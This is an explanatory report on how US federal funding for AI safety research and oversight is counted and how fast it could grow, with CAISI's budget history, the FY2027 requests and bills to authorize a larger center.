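# US federal spending on AI safety research and oversight: how much there is and how fast it could grow

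## How the federal government counts the money it spends

US federal spending on AI safety pays for making artificial intelligence reliable and secure, testing the most capable systems for dangers, and overseeing the companies that build and use them. The government publishes no total. The money is spread across the budgets of many departments, often as small sums inside large accounts, so anyone who wants to estimate current spending, or what it could be in a few years, has to add up the pieces.

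"Spend" and "budget" each have several meanings in federal accounting, and the meaning chosen can greatly change a forecast about AI safety funding. For example, a prediction market has offered traders questions like whether the government could spend a thousandth of its budget on AI safety within a few years. A thousandth of everything the government paid out in fiscal year 2026 is $7.4 billion, but a thousandth of its research budget is only about $200 million. (A fiscal year, or FY, runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends.) The government's best-known AI safety office, the Commerce Department's center for testing advanced AI, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026. It gets about $10 million a year, so the larger target is some 700 times its budget. Other agencies also pay for AI safety work, so the true gap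 between current spending and that target is narrower.

### From request to payment

Funding such as CAISI's starts as a line in the president's budget request, the annual proposal to Congress. The request has no legal force, and Congress departs from it freely. In *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm of Congress, reports that for FY2026 lawmakers gave each of the five agencies that pay for most federal research more than the president had requested. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, got 124% more than requested.

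Readers can conclude little from a headline figure in a budget request. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration requested $28.0 million for CAISI in FY2027, up from $11.0 million. The same request would cut CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from $1,847 million to $854 million, while the House bill would give NIST $1,300 million. All of these FY2027 figures were still proposals in early December 2026.

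Authorizations are mistaken for spending more often than requests are, because they are laws. An authorization creates a program or sets a ceiling on its funding, but provides no money. According to CRS's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, NSF was authorized to receive $17.8 billion for FY2026, $13.9 billion more than the president requested. Congress appropriated about $8.8 billion, about half the authorized amount. A law authorizing a billion dollars for AI safety research would add nothing to spending unless Congress also appropriated the money, which it might never do.

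An appropriation is a law that gives an agency authority to spend. President Trump signed the FY2026 act covering the Commerce Department on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year it funds. According to James (2026), *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, the act provided $82.6 billion across the departments and agencies it covers, including $11.1 billion for Commerce. NIST receives its share through three accounts, described in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). CAISI draws on the largest, a research account of $1.249 billion.

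Congress usually gives directions for individual programs in the committee reports or explanatory statements that accompany a bill. Agencies generally follow this "report language", though it has less legal force than the statute. For FY2026, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, the language calls for no less than $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have spent well under that amount on CAISI and still complied.

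Account totals can also mislead. NIST's research account grew by 46% between FY2025 and FY2026, but the laboratory money in it, which pays for federal measurement science, fell from $857 million to $844 million. The $405 million for outside projects that members of Congress had picked more than accounted for the increase.

Once the appropriations act is in force, the executive branch reviews the agency's plan for the money. The agency can then commit the money by hiring staff, signing contracts or awarding grants. Budget officials call such a commitment an obligation. Budget authority is the legal permission to make obligations, and an outlay is the payment that follows. Outlays are the usual measure of the size of the federal budget.

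Outlays can trail appropriations by years, because money for construction contracts takes much longer to spend than money for salaries. *An Analysis of Spending Proposals in the President's 2027 Budget* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates costs for Congress, provides a large example. The president proposed $350 billion in extra defense money, mainly for the defense industry and for new technology such as drones and AI infrastructure. If Congress agreed, CBO expects outlays of $15 billion in the first year, $230 billion over the first three years, and $335 billion over ten. A forecast of "spending" in a given year therefore has to specify whether it means appropriations or outlays. The difference is small for an office that mostly pays salaries, but for a new program that has to build laboratories, it could determine whether the forecast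 is right.

Some appropriated money never becomes an outlay. Congress can rescind it, meaning cancel it before the agency has committed it. Republicans have used rescissions several times to cut the tax agency's funding under the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026). The White House can also try a "pocket rescission", asking Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress acts. The law firm Akin expects the Democrats in line to lead the appropriations committees from January, who consider pocket rescissions illegal, to insist on restrictions (*The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026).

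Agencies also transfer money between accounts and shift it between purposes within one account, which can make changes in funding hard to explain. For example, Congress held FY2025 funding at the FY2024 level, but when the Congressional Research Service (CRS) added up federal research funding, figures from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, showed it falling by $10.2 billion, more than a thousandth of the whole federal budget. Transfers, rescissions, leftover money from earlier years and shifts within accounts could each have contributed, but CRS could not determine the exact cause.

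### Money outside the regular bills

Congress is supposed to fund the agencies each year through twelve appropriations bills. When the bills are late, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running, usually at last year's rate. The current one, which the House cleared on 1 September 2026, extends FY2026 appropriations through 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). A program that had no money last year has no funding to extend. Congress can make exceptions, called "anomalies", and OMB's requests for the next stopgap include $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis moon program (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026).

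A supplemental appropriation adds money partway through a year, typically for a war or a disaster. Congress can also appropriate money in advance for later years. The 2021 infrastructure law, with later changes, supplied $64 billion for 2026 that way.

Annual appropriations bills provide discretionary money and in practice need 60 votes in the Senate. Reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, normally provides mandatory money, which is spent under standing laws, as Social Security benefits are. In June 2026, however, Congress used reconciliation to give $70 billion to two immigration and border agencies for work that the annual bills usually fund, and CBO counts that sum as mandatory. Congress could fund a large AI program the same way, and a tally of only the twelve annual appropriations bills would miss it.

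### What a share of the budget is worth

The government paid out $7.40 trillion in FY2026, 6% more than the year before, according to the Treasury figures in WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) had projected $7.45 trillion in February, including $1.88 trillion of discretionary outlays, about a quarter of the total.

Total funding for research and development (R&D) is harder to determine, because CRS gives a government-wide total only for the FY2026 request. That request was for $181.4 billion of budget authority, a fifth of which was defense money that the administration expected from reconciliation. Congress then gave the National Institutes of Health alone $19.6 billion more than requested. Adding the two makes $201 billion, close to the actual FY2024 total of $202.3 billion, so $200 billion is a fair working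 figure.

| Base | Size | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total outlays, FY2026 | $7.40 trillion | $740 million | $7.4 billion | $74 billion |
| Discretionary outlays, FY2026 | $1.88 trillion | $188 million | $1.9 billion | $19 billion |
| Federal R&D, FY2026 (approximate) | $200 billion | $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Total outlays, FY2036 (projected) | $11.42 trillion | $1.1 billion | $11.4 billion | $114 billion |
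| Discretionary outlays, FY2036 (projected) | $2.24 trillion | $224 million | $2.2 billion | $22 billion |

A target set as a percentage of total federal outlays is 37 times as large in dollars as the same percentage of federal R&D. CAISI's $10 million is about 0.005% of federal R&D, half the lowest target in that row. It is 0.00014% of total outlays, for which the lowest target is 74 times CAISI's $10 million.

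"The federal budget" most naturally means total outlays. Three quarters of that money goes to Social Security, Medicare, other mandatory programs and interest on the debt, which the committees that would fund an AI safety program can't allocate. Unless Congress used reconciliation, the $7.4 billion would have to come from the remaining quarter, discretionary spending, and would be 0.4% of it. The $7.4 billion is also two thirds of what the entire Commerce Department received in its regular FY2026 appropriation.

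CBO's figures imply that total outlays will grow 4.4% a year to 2036, driven by Social Security, Medicare and interest, while discretionary outlays will grow 1.8% a year. At a steady 4.4%, total outlays would reach about $8.8 trillion in FY2030, and a thousandth of that would be $8.8 billion. A program that grew only as fast as the discretionary budget would shrink every year relative to a target set as a share of total outlays.

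These projections follow current law and do not predict what Congress will do. The law requires CBO to assume that discretionary funding rises with inflation, which means budget authority grows 2.3% a year. At that rate, the R&D figure would reach roughly $250 billion in 2036. The president's plan would instead cut civilian agencies' discretionary funding from $857 billion in 2026 to $575 billion in 2036.

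### When new money can arrive

| Step | FY2026 | FY2027 | FY2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's request reaches Congress | May 2025 | 3 April 2026 | Due 1 February 2027 |
| Fiscal year begins | 1 October 2025 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2027 |
| Full-year law for the Commerce Department | 23 January 2026 | Not passed by early December 2026 | |
| Fiscal year ends | 30 September 2026 | 30 September 2027 | 30 September 2028 |

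The president's budget request is legally due on the first Monday in February, but the administration submitted each of the last two at least two months late.

The FY2027 request was settled long ago, and the decision now lies with Congress, which had enacted none of the twelve appropriations bills by the end of November. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expects another stopgap lasting until February or March. OMB has asked for one through 31 March. If the stopgap lasts until then, agencies would learn their full-year budgets halfway through the fiscal year and have six months to hire and sign contracts with any increase. Even a generous FY2027 appropriation might therefore show up mostly in FY2028 outlays.

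Work on the FY2028 budget began well before Congress had finished the one for FY2027. Gates and Szakal wrote in June 2026 that NIST's FY2028 request was already moving through the Commerce Department and would then go to OMB for review. By December, an agency has little room left to add a new idea to that request, though Congress can still add money on its own. If Congress is as late with FY2028 as it was with FY2026, it will set the full-year amounts in January 2028.

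A program that an agency first proposes in the spring of 2027 goes into the FY2029 budget request. It cannot receive money before 1 October 2028, when that fiscal year begins, unless Congress funds it sooner by adding it to an earlier regular appropriations bill or by passing a supplemental or reconciliation bill.

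## Deciding what counts as AI safety spending

The total for federal spending on AI safety depends on what counts as safety. The Air Force tests how well target-recognition software copes with changing conditions, and CAISI checks the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Someone who fears losing control of advanced AI would count only CAISI's work, while someone who wants AI to be dependable wherever the government uses it would count both.

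Three definitions cover most of what people mean by the term. Each contains everything in the one above it.

| Count | What it admits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Testing advanced AI for dangerous abilities; research on keeping it under human control | Research on the reliability of ordinary AI; regulators |
| Middle | The narrow count, plus research, standards and testing meant to make any AI reliable and secure | Research to make AI more capable; AI used to make other things safer; regulators |
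| Broad | The middle count, plus regulators' oversight of AI products and companies | Agencies' purchases of AI for their own use |

The narrow count suits people concerned about catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone carry out a devastating attack. They would learn little about spending on those dangers from a total that included research on errors in medical imaging. But few agencies describe their work in these terms, so the narrow count relies on a handful of identifiable budget lines and probably misses relevant research inside larger grants.

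Agencies' own descriptions of their research are closer to the middle count. The *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) from the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy, puts research on understanding and controlling AI under the same heading as research on protecting it from attack. It has no heading for severe risks. Research on different AI systems also overlaps, since a method for working out how a model reaches its answers could help with both a hospital's diagnostic tool and the most advanced chatbot. But the middle count is hard to apply consistently. Almost every AI project includes some work on reliability, so two careful people could reach quite different totals.

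This report uses the broad count because it covers oversight as well as research. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff who review AI medical devices may do no research, but they can keep an unsafe product off the market. Regulators seldom give AI its own budget line, so most of the spending that the broad count adds has to be calculated from estimates of staff time.

Any of the three definitions of "AI safety spending" is defensible, so a forecast question needs to name one and use it for both the starting and final figures. Otherwise, a switch from a narrow definition to a broad one will look like rapid growth.

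### The nearest thing to an official tally

The 2026 supplement is the latest annual report of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program, through which agencies coordinate their computing research. A 1991 law requires the report, and a later law added AI spending to its contents. This edition came out late, in May 2026, a year after the president sent Congress the FY2026 request it covers. The previous edition came out in November 2024. If the next edition is equally late, figures for the FY2027 request would come out in spring 2027.

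Agencies sort their computing research into twelve categories, one of which is AI. "Core" AI spending is the money in that category, which funds programs mainly about AI. "Crosscut" AI spending is the AI portion of programs in the other eleven, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis. The total for AI research is the sum of the two. For example, NITRD classifies research on attacks that exploit flaws in an AI system's goals as core, because the problem is unique to AI, but puts general cybersecurity research in another category.

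| Federal AI research | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimated | FY2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | $2,237 million | $2,357 million | $1,834 million |
| Crosscut | $1,674 million | $1,834 million | $989 million |
| Total | $3,911 million | $4,191 million | $2,823 million |

The one-third drop in FY2026 is only what the president proposed. Congress gave the main research agencies more than he requested, so the FY2025 estimate is a better guide to present spending. That estimate is also a useful upper limit on spending for unclassified safety research, and the full amount is less than 0.06% of federal outlays. Each percent of it that counts as safety adds $42 million, about four times CAISI's budget.

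The figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) reports more than half of the AI spending in the crosscut. In each of the three years, AI makes up 40.3% of NIH's large-scale data research and 37.7% of its research on how people interact with computers. This suggests that NIH applies a fixed percentage to each category instead of reviewing its projects each year.

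The total for a given year also changes between editions. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) put AI research in FY2024 at $3.0 billion, including supplemental money. The 2026 edition puts the same year at $3.9 billion. Comparing FY2024 in the older edition with FY2025 in the newer one gives growth of 39%, while using the newer edition for both years gives 7%.

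NITRD's website wrongly describes these totals as "nondefense". The Pentagon, including its research agency DARPA, accounts for about a third of the FY2025 total for core AI. The totals do leave out classified programs, as Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* points out. The National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research arm both take part in NITRD, but neither has a row in the budget tables.

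That gap matters most for the narrow count. A June 2026 executive order provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to the machine-written summary in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies. Spending on these tests could grow a great deal without appearing in a public tally.

### Why the tally has no safety figure

The 2026 supplement describes six focus areas within core AI but gives no dollar amount for any of them. The one closest to safety, "security and resilience of AI systems", combines research on controlling AI with research on countering cyberattacks that use AI, so even a dollar figure for that area would have to be split to estimate safety spending.

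The 2024 edition came with an inventory of programs, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024). It lists 17 programs under the heading "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems", again without dollar amounts. They include a NASA effort to protect aviation from false GPS signals and an NIH advisory committee on biotechnology. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, is not under that heading but appears under both ethics and partnerships. NIST's guidelines for "red-teaming" AI, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, are under shared datasets.

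The total cost of the 17 programs would therefore include work that has little to do with AI safety and leave out CAISI. The inventory also needs checking line by line, because its entry on the safety of navigation systems has the same description as an entry on an autonomous Apache helicopter, presumably through a pasting error. The 2026 edition has no inventory.

Program names are just as unreliable. The Commerce Department dropped "Safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name in June 2025, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the institute's main role seemed more or less unchanged. A search of budget documents for "AI safety" would have suggested that the program had ended.

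Since autumn 2026, a search for "artificial intelligence" can miss federal AI programs, because on 29 September President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so the new term covers the same technologies. NITRD's AI working group now calls itself the Super Intelligence R&D group and describes its work since 2018 under that name. In November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office and kept its existing programs, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). A search of federal records now needs both sets of terms, and "super intelligence research" in those records does not necessarily mean research on the dangers of machines smarter than people.

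### What contract data measures

The largest published figures for federal AI spending come from contracts. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), part of a series for the Brookings Institution think tank, covers 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion.

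These figures measure what the government buys from companies, and the Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value. They include a contract for battlefield software if its description mentions AI. Because they cover only contracts, they leave out university grants for research on controlling AI and the salaries of CAISI's staff. The search would also miss a contract to test an AI model if its description used the term "software assurance" instead of "AI".

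The sums are also hard to convert into annual spending. The $7.2 billion covers about two and a half years, or about $2.9 billion a year. The $91.8 billion in potential value is the most the government could pay if it used every option in the contracts, and many of the contracts don't set the price of each order in advance. Treating that total as one year's spending on AI safety would put the spending above 1% of the federal budget.

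Growth rates have a similar problem. Denford and colleagues report that committed money rose 966% from their previous analysis, but that analysis covered only about 20 months. Per year, the increase was still roughly sevenfold, though this doesn't show whether safety research grew.

Contracts can still help an analyst estimate spending on a single program. If an agency hires a company to red-team AI models, the contract may give a price that the agency's budget does not. The analyst then has to read the description of the work and add only the cost that the agency's budget line does not already cover.

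### Placing real budget lines

Whether a budget line counts as AI safety spending should depend on the purpose of the money, not the line's title or the heading above it. When a line pays for several things and the agency gives no breakdown, a range from none of the line to all of it is more honest than a guess.

| Budget line or program | Amount | Count |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, FY2026 | Up to $10 million | Narrow |
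| Rest of NIST's AI research and measurement, FY2026 | At least $45 million | Middle, in part |
| Nuclear security agency's testing of AI models, FY2025 | $30 million increase requested | Narrow |
| Homeland Security research on AI security, software and privacy, FY2025 | $16 million increase requested | Middle, in part |
| NIST's Secure AI program | No separate figure | Middle |
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | No separate figure | None |
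| Army's assurance work on an autonomous Apache | No separate figure | Middle |
| TRAILS, a research institute | No separate figure | Middle, in part |

CAISI mainly tests advanced models. It also works on voluntary standards, some of which may have little to do with severe risks, but its budget is small enough that including all of it makes little difference to the count. The rest of NIST's AI money funds a wider mix of work. It includes methods for testing AI, which belong in the middle count, and brain-inspired computer hardware for faster and more efficient AI, which doesn't belong in any of the counts.

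The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, requested $30 million for computing facilities to red-team leading AI models from companies and open-source developers, in areas such as the use of force and threats to critical infrastructure. This work fits the narrow count well, but the $30 million was only a request. National Science and Technology Council figures for FY2025 later listed an estimated $80 million for all of NNSA's core AI research, $22 million more than the request for that research. The estimate has no separate figure for red-teaming, and the agency also uses AI to make warhead development cheaper and faster. The $30 million should not be counted as actual spending until a later document confirms it.

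The Homeland Security request combines AI security with software assurance, data security and privacy. Because the request gives no breakdown, the middle count could include anywhere from zero to $16 million of it. The department reported the increase under cybersecurity, so an analyst who looked only at core AI would miss it.

Security work is easy to misclassify because protecting AI systems and using AI to protect other systems have similar names. NIST's Secure AI program develops standards and test facilities for protecting machine-learning systems from attack, so it belongs in the middle count. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge builds AI systems that find and fix weaknesses in other software, so all three counts leave it out. The June 2026 executive order (Federal Register, 2026) contains a good deal on cyber defense, so money spent under it will need the same sorting.

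It is better to record spending on defenses against AI-assisted attacks as a separate item, which readers can add if they want to. Someone whose main fear is that AI will make devastating cyberattacks easy could reasonably count cyber defense as AI safety, since it reduces that danger. But the same reasoning would include vaccines, because AI might help somebody make a pathogen, and much of the security budget would then count as AI safety.

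Whether military testing belongs in the middle count depends on what the test is meant to find out. The Army's work on the autonomous Apache counts as reliability research because it develops a way to establish when people can trust the aircraft's software. The inventory lists the Air Force's Autonomous Air Combat Operations program under standards and benchmarks, but the middle count excludes it because it tests capability, namely whether AI can carry out combat missions proficiently. Many weapons trials will test both reliability and capability, and only their test plans could show how much of each.

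NSF and NIST support TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society. It studies what trust in AI involves, how the public can take part in designing AI, and how institutions should govern it. Only part of the institute's money belongs in the middle count. Its work on trustworthiness qualifies, but research on public participation may improve decisions about AI without making any system more reliable.

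### Errors that distort the total

TRAILS also shows how easily an analyst can overcount by including a whole program when only part of it concerns safety. It is one of the National AI Research Institutes, for which five agencies planned to spend $69 million in FY2024. Other institutes in the program work on subjects such as agriculture and education. Including all $69 million in the middle count because TRAILS studies trustworthiness would add nearly seven times CAISI's budget, most of it for other research.

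Grant announcements are also easy to misread because they usually give the total for several years. An award of $20 million over five years pays for about $4 million of work a year, but a tally of obligations can count the full $20 million in the first year and nothing in later years. According to National Science and Technology Council figures, the Agriculture Department's share of funding for the AI institutes fell from $40 million in FY2023 to $8 million in FY2024. This was probably because the department had committed several years' money at once. Treating $40 million as a normal year's funding would exaggerate both the program's size and its later decline.

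If two agencies, such as NSF and NIST, jointly fund a grant and each announces its full value, adding the announcements counts the grant twice. Counting only what each agency pays from its own appropriation avoids this. In FY2024, NIST's share of the funding for all the AI institutes was $1.3 million and NSF's was $52.3 million.

Combining tallies can also count the same money twice. The crosscut figures are already part of the other eleven NITRD categories, so adding them to the full NITRD total counts them again. The FY2025 figures include $38 million for AI research at the FDA. An estimate of everything the FDA spends on overseeing AI might include some of the same staff, and the broad count should include them only once.

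In an April letter to House appropriators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) put CAISI's share of NIST's $55 million for AI at $10 million. The two figures are especially easy to confuse. Reporting the $55 million as CAISI's budget overstates it more than fivefold and makes the $28 million requested for CAISI in FY2027 look like a cut of almost half, when it would more than double the center's budget.

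## The budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing center

The $10 million in ARI's letter is the most common figure for CAISI's budget, but other sources give $11 million or $15 million for the same year. All three figures are for the same office, which has had several names. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and it became CAISI in 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI.

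### What the center has received

Congress gave the center $10 million in each of FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Biden administration had requested more than that for FY2025, but the exact amount is unconfirmed.

CAISI also borrowed $10 million from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, spreads the loan over FY2025 and FY2026 and so puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million.

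| Fiscal year | Appropriated | Borrowed, if split evenly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| FY2025 | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| FY2026 | Up to $10 million | $5 million | Up to $15 million |
| FY2027 | Not settled ($27 million requested) | Unknown | Not settled |

The real split may have been less even. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a transfer of $4.3 million in FY2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, and describes it only as being for "IT modernization". If this was the first part of CAISI's loan, $5.7 million remained for FY2026. But NIST's figures for FY2026, compiled partway through the year, show no such transfer. The $15 million for FY2026 is therefore less certain than the $10 million.

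CAISI may also have to pay back much of the loan. In February 2024 the fund began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and in May 2025 it began to favor full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. Under those rules CAISI would owe between $5 million and $10 million, up to a full year's appropriation. In June 2026 Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, offered and then withdrew an amendment on CAISI's funding and the "reimbursement of loans". An analyst who counts the loan as spending in FY2025 and FY2026 should subtract any repayments from later years' budgets to avoid counting the same money twice.

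Appropriations are also a poor guide to when NIST commits its AI money. In FY2025 the agency had $51.0 million for its whole AI program, including CAISI, and committed $38.2 million of it. For FY2026 it planned to use money left over from earlier years to commit $70.0 million, against an appropriation of $56.0 million. Its AI commitments would thus grow 83% in a year when its appropriation grew 10%. NIST doesn't report commitments for CAISI alone, so the center could have committed well under $10 million in one year and well over $10 million in the next.

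### Why the same year has three figures

The $10 million figure is the most CAISI can receive from the FY2026 appropriation, and the $15 million figure adds half of the loan. Both are reasonable, but someone who starts from $15 million and later checks only the appropriation will wrongly record a drop in funding.

The $11 million comes from NIST's FY2027 request, which describes it as CAISI's "existing base". NIST does not explain the extra million, but inflation probably accounts for it. Agencies calculate the base by adjusting the previous year's appropriation for higher pay and prices, before adding or subtracting the administration's proposed changes. For NIST's AI program, the inflation adjustment was $0.947 million. Adding all of it to CAISI's $10 million gives $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million.

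The same adjustment explains why sources disagree about the FY2027 request. NIST asks Congress for an increase of $16.053 million on top of the $11 million base, "for a total effort of $27 million". Without rounding, the sum is exactly $27 million:

$10.000 million + $0.947 million + $16.053 million = $27.000 million

The slides by NIST's Gates and Szakal instead show CAISI's budget rising by $17.0 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. That $17.0 million is the increase for the entire AI program, from the $56.0 million appropriated for FY2026 to the $73.0 million requested, and it includes the inflation adjustment. Gates and Szakal therefore appear to count the adjustment twice, in both the $11.0 million and the increase.

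Another possible explanation is that CAISI started from $11 million. NIST's AI program received $56 million in FY2026, $1 million more than the minimum Congress had directed, and NIST may have assigned that extra $1 million to CAISI despite the $10 million maximum. Even so, $27 million is the better figure for the request because it appears in the formal document NIST sent to Congress.

The choice of starting figure has a much larger effect on growth rates. An increase to $27 million is 170% from $10 million but 80% from $15 million, and the slides' figures give 155%. The 170% rate is the right one for a forecast about appropriations, because the $10 million and the $27 million are both regular appropriations, the first enacted and the second proposed.

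### What the FY2027 request would buy

The $16 million for CAISI is the only program increase in NIST's request. The administration would cut NIST's quantum research by $29.5 million, its biotechnology work by $20.4 million and its cybersecurity and privacy work by $4.5 million. CAISI clearly has some standing with the people who wrote the budget, though its increase took little money, less than 2% of the cuts they proposed elsewhere in the agency.

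About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. Most of that belongs in the narrow count. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, aimed at "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Some of those evaluations might concern severe risks, but a test of a model's political slant would not. Counting CAISI's whole $27 million budget as narrow spending could therefore overstate the narrow count by several million dollars.

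NIST would use the increase to create 34 positions, nearly all for scientists, engineers and other specialists, including two experts in offensive cyber operations. Most of the positions would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. NIST assumes that hiring delays would limit the first year's work to that of 25 full-time employees.

Pay and benefits would take $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. NIST would spend another $5.1 million on research contracts and services from outside suppliers, $1.9 million on communications and utilities, and $1.8 million on equipment. The rest would go to smaller items such as grants and supplies.

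Congress has not yet decided whether to provide any of this money. The House bill would give NIST's laboratories, whose budget includes CAISI, $725.4 million, slightly less than the $729.2 million the president requested. To give CAISI the full $27 million within that total, the House would have to cut the rest of the laboratories' work more than the president proposed.

The amounts the House and Senate committees would give CAISI itself are unconfirmed. The slides by Gates and Szakal break down the House bill only by account. The opening summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields the bill supports but gives no amount. Anyone updating the estimate can check the NIST passages of that statement and of House Report 119-652, which accompanies the House's *Commerce,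 Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026).

Even if Congress provides the full increase, a stopgap funding bill lasting until March would delay hiring, so NIST would probably get less than the 25 full-time years of work it planned for.

### Bills to authorize a larger center

CAISI has received money for three years without a law that establishes it or defines its duties. Several members of Congress want to pass one. The bill that has made the most progress is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026.

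The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that Obernolte put before the committee, would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032. That is twice what CAISI received for FY2026, but $7 million less than the president requested for FY2027. The section establishing the center would expire five years after it became law. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the center's legal basis would have ended in December 2031, about two months into FY2032, the last year for which the bill authorizes money.

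Obernolte considers $20 million too little. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he explained that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need, but that this should be clearer by the time the full House took up the bill. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Lofgren said she would have voted for the $100 million.

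Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a more procedural reason. According to two people familiar with the discussions, a House rule prevents a bill like this one from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. The two explanations could both be true, since a sponsor who can't get a larger figure past the rules has good reason to leave the question for later. But a forecast depends on which was the main obstacle, because a persuasive cost estimate could help resolve uncertainty about CAISI's needs, while the appropriators would have to raise the ceiling.

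The $100 million also appears in the Great American AI Act, a broader draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would move CAISI out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing the organizations that audit AI companies' models. The two had published the bill as a discussion draft but had not introduced it when Transformer reported on it in July. Licensing and supervising auditors would be new work for CAISI, so some of the $100 million would go to that rather than to expanding its current testing. Money for the supervision would belong in the broad count.

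Obernolte repeated his figure at a hearing in July, when he asked Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, whether CAISI had enough resources. Kratsios agreed that it could benefit from more but did not endorse an amount. Both parties and the White House have therefore shown interest in a larger center. But none of these authorizations would provide any money, and no published cost estimate supports the $100 million.

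H.R. 9363 would require the Commerce Department to report CAISI's budget to Congress every year. Forecasters would then have an official figure instead of having to work it out from budget justifications and slides.

Commerce could also fund CAISI without a new appropriation. IFP suggests moving funds within NIST's research account, or drawing on a departmental fund for one-time expenses that typically has tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could pay CAISI to test models for them. But Congress has limited the first option. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the FY2026 agreement stops agencies from shifting money to create or eliminate programs, or to cut a program's funding by more than 5%, unless Congress approves. CAISI could probably gain a few million dollars this way, but not enough to fund a center several times its present size.

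### What a fully equipped center might cost

In May 2026, IFP published the most detailed public estimate of CAISI's needs. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration has given CAISI, mostly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, estimated how many people each would take, and added the costs of supporting them. IFP estimated that a limited center, which could run basic tests and write basic standards, would need $26 million a year, while one equipped to do everything on the list would need $84 million.

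| Part of the $84 million estimate | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | About $32 million |

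The last row is what remains after subtracting the four areas of work, which come to $52 million, from the total.

IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top step of the government's regular pay scale in Washington. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other operating costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee. It adds 10% for further overhead, then adds 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

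Taken together, these assumptions give a cost of about $454,000 per employee:

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

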